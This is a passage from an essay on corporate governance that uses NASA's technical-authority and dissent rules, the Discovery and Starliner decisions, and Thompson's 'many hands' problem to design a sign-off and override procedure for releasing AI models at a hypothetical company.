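NASA appoints and funds the technical authorities separately from the programmes, so a manager cannot cut the budget of an engineer who says no. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explains that the technical authorities' decisions on requirements they have set are binding, though a manager who disagrees can ask for a review at a higher level. Yet the handbook states that the technical authorities' responsibilities do not diminish the manager's, and that the manager is "still ultimately responsible" for safe conduct and a successful outcome. After an accident, the manager could not use an engineer's signature as an excuse for going ahead, and the engineer would still have to explain the signature.

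According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), employees who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or formally dissent. If they dissent, both sides must write down the facts they agree on, then jointly present their positions to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing, up to NASA's Administrator. Anyone who overrules a lower-level authority or rejects a dissent must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to that person's superiors. The technical authorities are responsible for guiding dissents through this process. Thiokol was a contractor, but an equivalent route would have taken its engineers' objection to Aldrich and Moore.

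The technical authorities are less independent near the top. NASA's associate administrator oversees the directorates that run the missions and chairs the council that reviews them. The engineering and safety authorities also receive their powers through the associate administrator. This lets one person settle a deadlock. But an associate administrator who badly wanted a launch could pressure both the directorates and the technical authorities, and a dissenter could then appeal only to the Administrator.

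NASA also avoids giving decisions to a whole committee. Each of its four top councils has a chair who is the "sole decision authority", and the other members only advise, so the chair can't later say that the council decided.

The poll before a rocket launch divides the work more finely. The launch director asks each post in turn for a "go" or "no go", and the person at each post answers only for their own subject, such as the engines or the weather. The person at the weather desk doesn't have to judge whether the mission is worth the risk, but only they can report "go" for the weather. The launch director then gives or withholds the final "go".

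The launch of the shuttle Discovery in 2006 shows how an override works under such rules. At the review before the launch, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared "no go". They feared that foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle, as it had damaged Columbia. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly anyway and publicly explained why. He argued that if foam damaged Discovery, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew would have this refuge. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but if it had been lost, it would have been clear that he had decided to launch over their objections.

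### How the rules failed with Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on a test flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. It docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA and Boeing then argued over whether the astronauts should come home in it, and NASA eventually brought it back empty. That was a wise choice, because another thruster failed during the descent and left no spare for steering in one direction.

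A NASA investigation published in February 2026 found that managers had accepted the risk of thruster trouble before the flight without establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). They had therefore misjudged how serious the danger was. Formally accepting a risk does little good if the document describes it wrongly. NASA also knew too little about the spacecraft because it had taken what the investigators called a hands-off approach to the contract. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on an outside laboratory's test results without asking how the laboratory obtained them.

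During the flight it was also unclear who would decide. The investigation found that two NASA programmes and Boeing had overlapping roles (SpaceQ, 2026). Meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it settled the astronauts' return. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe, much as Thiokol's engineers had felt in 1986. Other witnesses described people ignoring dissent and berating safety engineers (Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*).

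Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, thought that if NASA had formally declared a mishap or a serious close call soon after the docking, it would have been much clearer to everyone who had authority over the crew's return. A company that wants a different person to take charge in an emergency should therefore decide beforehand who declares the emergency.

NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, placed some of the blame on NASA. He said in a NASA statement that Boeing had built Starliner but NASA had accepted it and launched two astronauts in it. He also promised "leadership accountability". When reporters asked what that would mean for the people running the programme, he gave few details and spoke instead about failures that had reached as high as the previous Administrator, who had already left. Leadership changes were to follow, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner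 CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

NASA had technical authorities and a route for dissent throughout the Starliner flight, but these rules could not make managers welcome objections or protect dissenters from being shouted down in meetings. The safety panel's annual report for 2025 named technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges (NASA). A company that copies NASA's rules will probably need someone to check whether people use them.

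### Designing responsibility before anything goes wrong

Thompson draws a similar conclusion from the problem of many hands. Many disasters stem from how an organisation has divided its work, so Thompson wants organisations to appoint people to watch for faults in that division and correct them or recommend corrections. Overseers who do nothing about a fault are answerable for that failure, even when many people caused the disaster itself.

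Overseers need to be independent and well informed, so that they cannot use pressure or ignorance as an excuse. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. The people who know an organisation best have usually worked there for years and learn a lot from friends inside it, which makes them less independent.

Thompson notes that his remedy for the problem of many hands is to add more hands, but with more precisely defined duties. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, one American agency both promoted offshore drilling and policed its safety. Thompson would give such conflicting tasks to different bodies. He would also add a body with a different point of view, such as a citizens' council, because experts on an industry tend to see things as the industry does. Where two bodies have equal standing, rules should require them to meet regularly and specify which one prevails if they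 disagree.

He is warier of placing one overseer above another, because each may repeat the work of the one below, and someone can always ask who oversees the last. A proposal from the financial crisis avoids this. Banks were paying rating agencies to judge the banks' own bonds, and could choose whichever agency was most generous. The US Senate passed an amendment, which Congress later dropped, under which an independent board would have assigned an agency to each new bond without checking the ratings itself. An AI company's trustees could similarly choose its outside testers without repeating the tests.

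Sharma, who works on international standards for AI, offers three tests of whether a company's safety rules would survive commercial pressure. He asks whether someone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company can afford the delay, and whether bypassing the rules has consequences. Thompson says little about money in this context, though a veto may be most likely to fail when the company can't afford to wait. A committee with an undisputed right to refuse may still approve a release if refusing would bankrupt the company.

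### A sign-off procedure for the hypothetical company

In the hypothetical company, the chief executive, the safety committee and the board each had a veto, and none noticed the section missing from the test report. The company could keep all three vetoes and ask each holder to answer a different question.

| Who | Question | Power over the release | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | What did the tests cover, and what did they leave out? | None | The accuracy of the list |
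| Safety committee | Are the safeguards adequate for every danger on the company's list? | Veto, which the board can override | Its finding |
| Board | Should the company accept the risk that remains? | Veto | Each director's own vote |
| Chief executive | Should the company release this model now, in this form? | Final decision to go ahead, once the others have approved | Going ahead |
| Outside investigator | Did the others do their jobs? | None, because the work starts afterwards | The quality of the review |

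The chief executive makes the release decision, and the company should say so publicly. The chief executive may ask a deputy to prepare the decision but remains responsible for it. The chief executive does not vote on the release as a director, since that would mean approving the same decision twice.

Each approver signs a short statement giving their answer, the evidence for it, the strongest reason to doubt it and anything they did not examine. Committee members and directors sign individually, and dissenters also give their reasons. If Thiokol's fax had followed this format, its author would have had to mention the engineers' objection or knowingly leave it out.

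Silence never counts as approval, and the staff who publish models should refuse to publish one until they have seen every signature, because GPT-4 was tested in India without the required approval. Testers need the safety committee's written consent to skip a test the committee requires. NASA likewise normally requires whoever set a requirement to approve any relief from it, and the next level of management is told about the request.

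The safety committee has two weeks to answer, and a tied vote counts as a refusal. If the committee refuses, it must say what would change its mind. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the chief executive can take the question to the board, which has five days to decide. Without appeals, several vetoes could block many harmless models. If three approvers each wrongly refused 10% of them, independently of one another, the company would hold back 27%. If appeals reversed two-thirds of those mistakes, the figure would fall to just under 10%. Appeals will also reverse some correct refusals, so an override needs a higher standard of explanation than an ordinary approval.

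Only the board can override the committee. It does so by a recorded vote before the release, and the directors who vote for it must answer the committee's reasons in writing. This follows Sharma, who wants every override to identify who made it and why before the model is released, so that a chief executive can't release it first and explain later. The company sends the record to the trustees the same day. If anyone bypasses the procedure, the matter goes promptly to the board, which must correct the fault and apply penalties it set in advance.

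The company also has to be able to afford the delay that a refusal would cause. Sharma suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before each launch, including computing bills, promises to customers and the effect on pay. The 90 days are an assumption for the stress test, not a recommended length. If the test shows a delay would cause a crisis, the company should renegotiate its deadlines or raise money before it asks for the committee's opinion.

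After any override or serious incident, an outside investigator reviews what each person did and reports to the trustees. The trustees choose the investigator but do not conduct the review, because they may have learned of an override in time to replace directors, and their own response also needs review.

NASA's rule about consent from the people at risk is harder to copy. An astronaut knows about the flight and can refuse to board, but thousands of hospitals can't agree to a release they have never heard of, and no spokesperson could truly consent for them. The company could still ask a few people who defend hospital networks whether they need time to prepare. It could attach their answer to the papers that the committee and the board read, but should label it as advice rather than consent.

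### A disputed release

Suppose that on 1 March the chief executive proposes releasing a model that an important customer expects on the 20th. The head of testing reports that staff had no time to test attacks on hospital networks. On 12 March the safety committee rejects the release by three votes to two and writes that a three-week test would settle the question. The chief executive thinks the existing safeguards are good enough.

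The chief executive might decide to wait. The test finds nothing alarming, all five committee members approve, the board accepts the remaining risk by five votes to two, and the company releases the model in April. Criminals then use it against hospitals by a method the test missed. The chief executive must explain the decision to go ahead, the head of testing the test, the committee members why they considered the safeguards adequate, and the directors their votes. The investigator may conclude that a competent tester would have missed the method too, in which case perhaps nobody deserves blame, even though everyone has had to answer for their part.

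Alternatively, the chief executive appeals and the board upholds the refusal by four votes to three, so the model stays unreleased. A month later, criminals using other tools attack a hospital that could have used the model to find its own weaknesses. The three committee members who refused must explain their finding, and the four directors must explain why they upheld it. The chief executive must explain why the company promised a delivery date before it had finished testing, but does not answer for the refusal.

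In the worst case, the board overrides the committee by four votes to three, the chief executive releases the model on 20 March, and it helps criminals shut down hospital computers. The four directors who voted for the override took over the committee's question, so they must answer for the missing test. The chief executive must also answer for the release, because the override permitted it but did not require it. The three committee members who refused answer only for the quality of their objection, which now looks sound. The two who would have approved must still explain their reasons, though they were outvoted. The trustees must explain what they did between receiving the record and the release. They might reasonably reply that a few days were too short to replace four directors, in which case the investigator would have found a fault in the governance design.

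If the committee had not answered by 15 March, the model's status would not have changed. The chief executive could have gone to the board, and the committee's members would have had to explain why they had not answered.

### Objections to the procedure

A company could name someone who has no real power and blame that person when things go wrong. In Thompson's example from government, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed a National Intelligence Director who would be personally responsible for coordinating America's intelligence agencies. The director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. Thompson argues that the people held accountable for an outcome should be those who contributed to it.

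This is a good reason to name the chief executive as the owner, rather than a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss. Anyone can also check the arrangement before an incident by asking when the named person last delayed something and what happened to them afterwards. Britain's rules for bankers try to prevent the problem by requiring formal responsibilities to match real power. An officer who finds a mismatch should be able to report it in writing to the board, which is then responsible if it doesn't fix it.

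Signed reasons may also make people more careful about what they write than about what they decide. A committee member who expects stockholders' lawyers to read a statement has reason to fill it with qualifications and raise the real concern by telephone. Evidence from central banking suggests that this problem is real but not overwhelming. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that less experienced members then came better prepared but took less part in open debate. They judged that the overall effect was probably beneficial.

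The hypothetical company would record only conclusions and reasons, not whole discussions as those transcripts did, so its committee could argue freely before anyone signed. Requiring the strongest reason for doubt also makes a bland statement look incomplete. But neither measure will help much if the company punishes people whose doubts prove embarrassing, and the Starliner witnesses show how easily colleagues can punish someone without any formal penalty.

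A third objection concerns decisions with two owners, such as the joint determination that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make. If both must agree, each is formally responsible for the whole decision. In practice, each may check less because the other is checking, and an outsider who asks who decided will be given two names. Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the trust, and the same question applies to the two officers. A company could keep both vetoes but divide the responsibility, so that the safety officer answers for whether the risk assessment is adequate and the chief executive answers for whether to go ahead in light of it. NASA divides the work between its technical authorities and its managers in much this way.

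### When a board should answer as one body

Many directors would reject individual statements and say that a board should answer as a whole, as a British cabinet does. Ministers argue in private, then all defend the decision in public or resign. Robin Cook resigned from the cabinet in March 2003 because he could not accept responsibility for going to war in Iraq without broader international support. Those who stayed shared responsibility for the war, whatever they had said in private.

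This arrangement lets ministers change their minds without embarrassment and make concessions that would look weak in public. It also prevents a minister from supporting an unpopular decision in private and then leaving a colleague to take the blame. Voters and Parliament can judge one government more easily than 20 ministers with separate excuses.

Collective responsibility works in a cabinet because Parliament can remove the whole government at once. If no one can dismiss the whole board, a statement that "the board takes responsibility" has few consequences for its members. In the hypothetical company, the trustees can replace only four of the seven directors, and without a record of the votes they might replace the wrong ones. The cabinet model also assumes that members who strongly disagree will resign. If a director resigns over a dangerous release, a duty of confidentiality may prevent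 them from explaining why, and the board loses the person most likely to object to the next one.

Collective answerability suits decisions that depend on shared judgement and that the board can revise later, such as how much risk to accept in general, which dangers to list and how much money to set aside for delays. For these decisions, the directors have the same papers, no single fact settles the matter, and the company needs a policy that everyone will carry out.

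It is better for directors to answer individually when they know different things or when a decision is hard to reverse. If only one of seven directors understands hacking, that director should not escape responsibility because the other six don't, and the six should not be blamed for a warning they couldn't interpret. Releasing a model can be hard to reverse because the company can't recall it once outsiders have copied it. The board could therefore answer collectively for its risk policy, while each director answers individually for each release, and the board could give written reasons whenever it overrides the safety committee.
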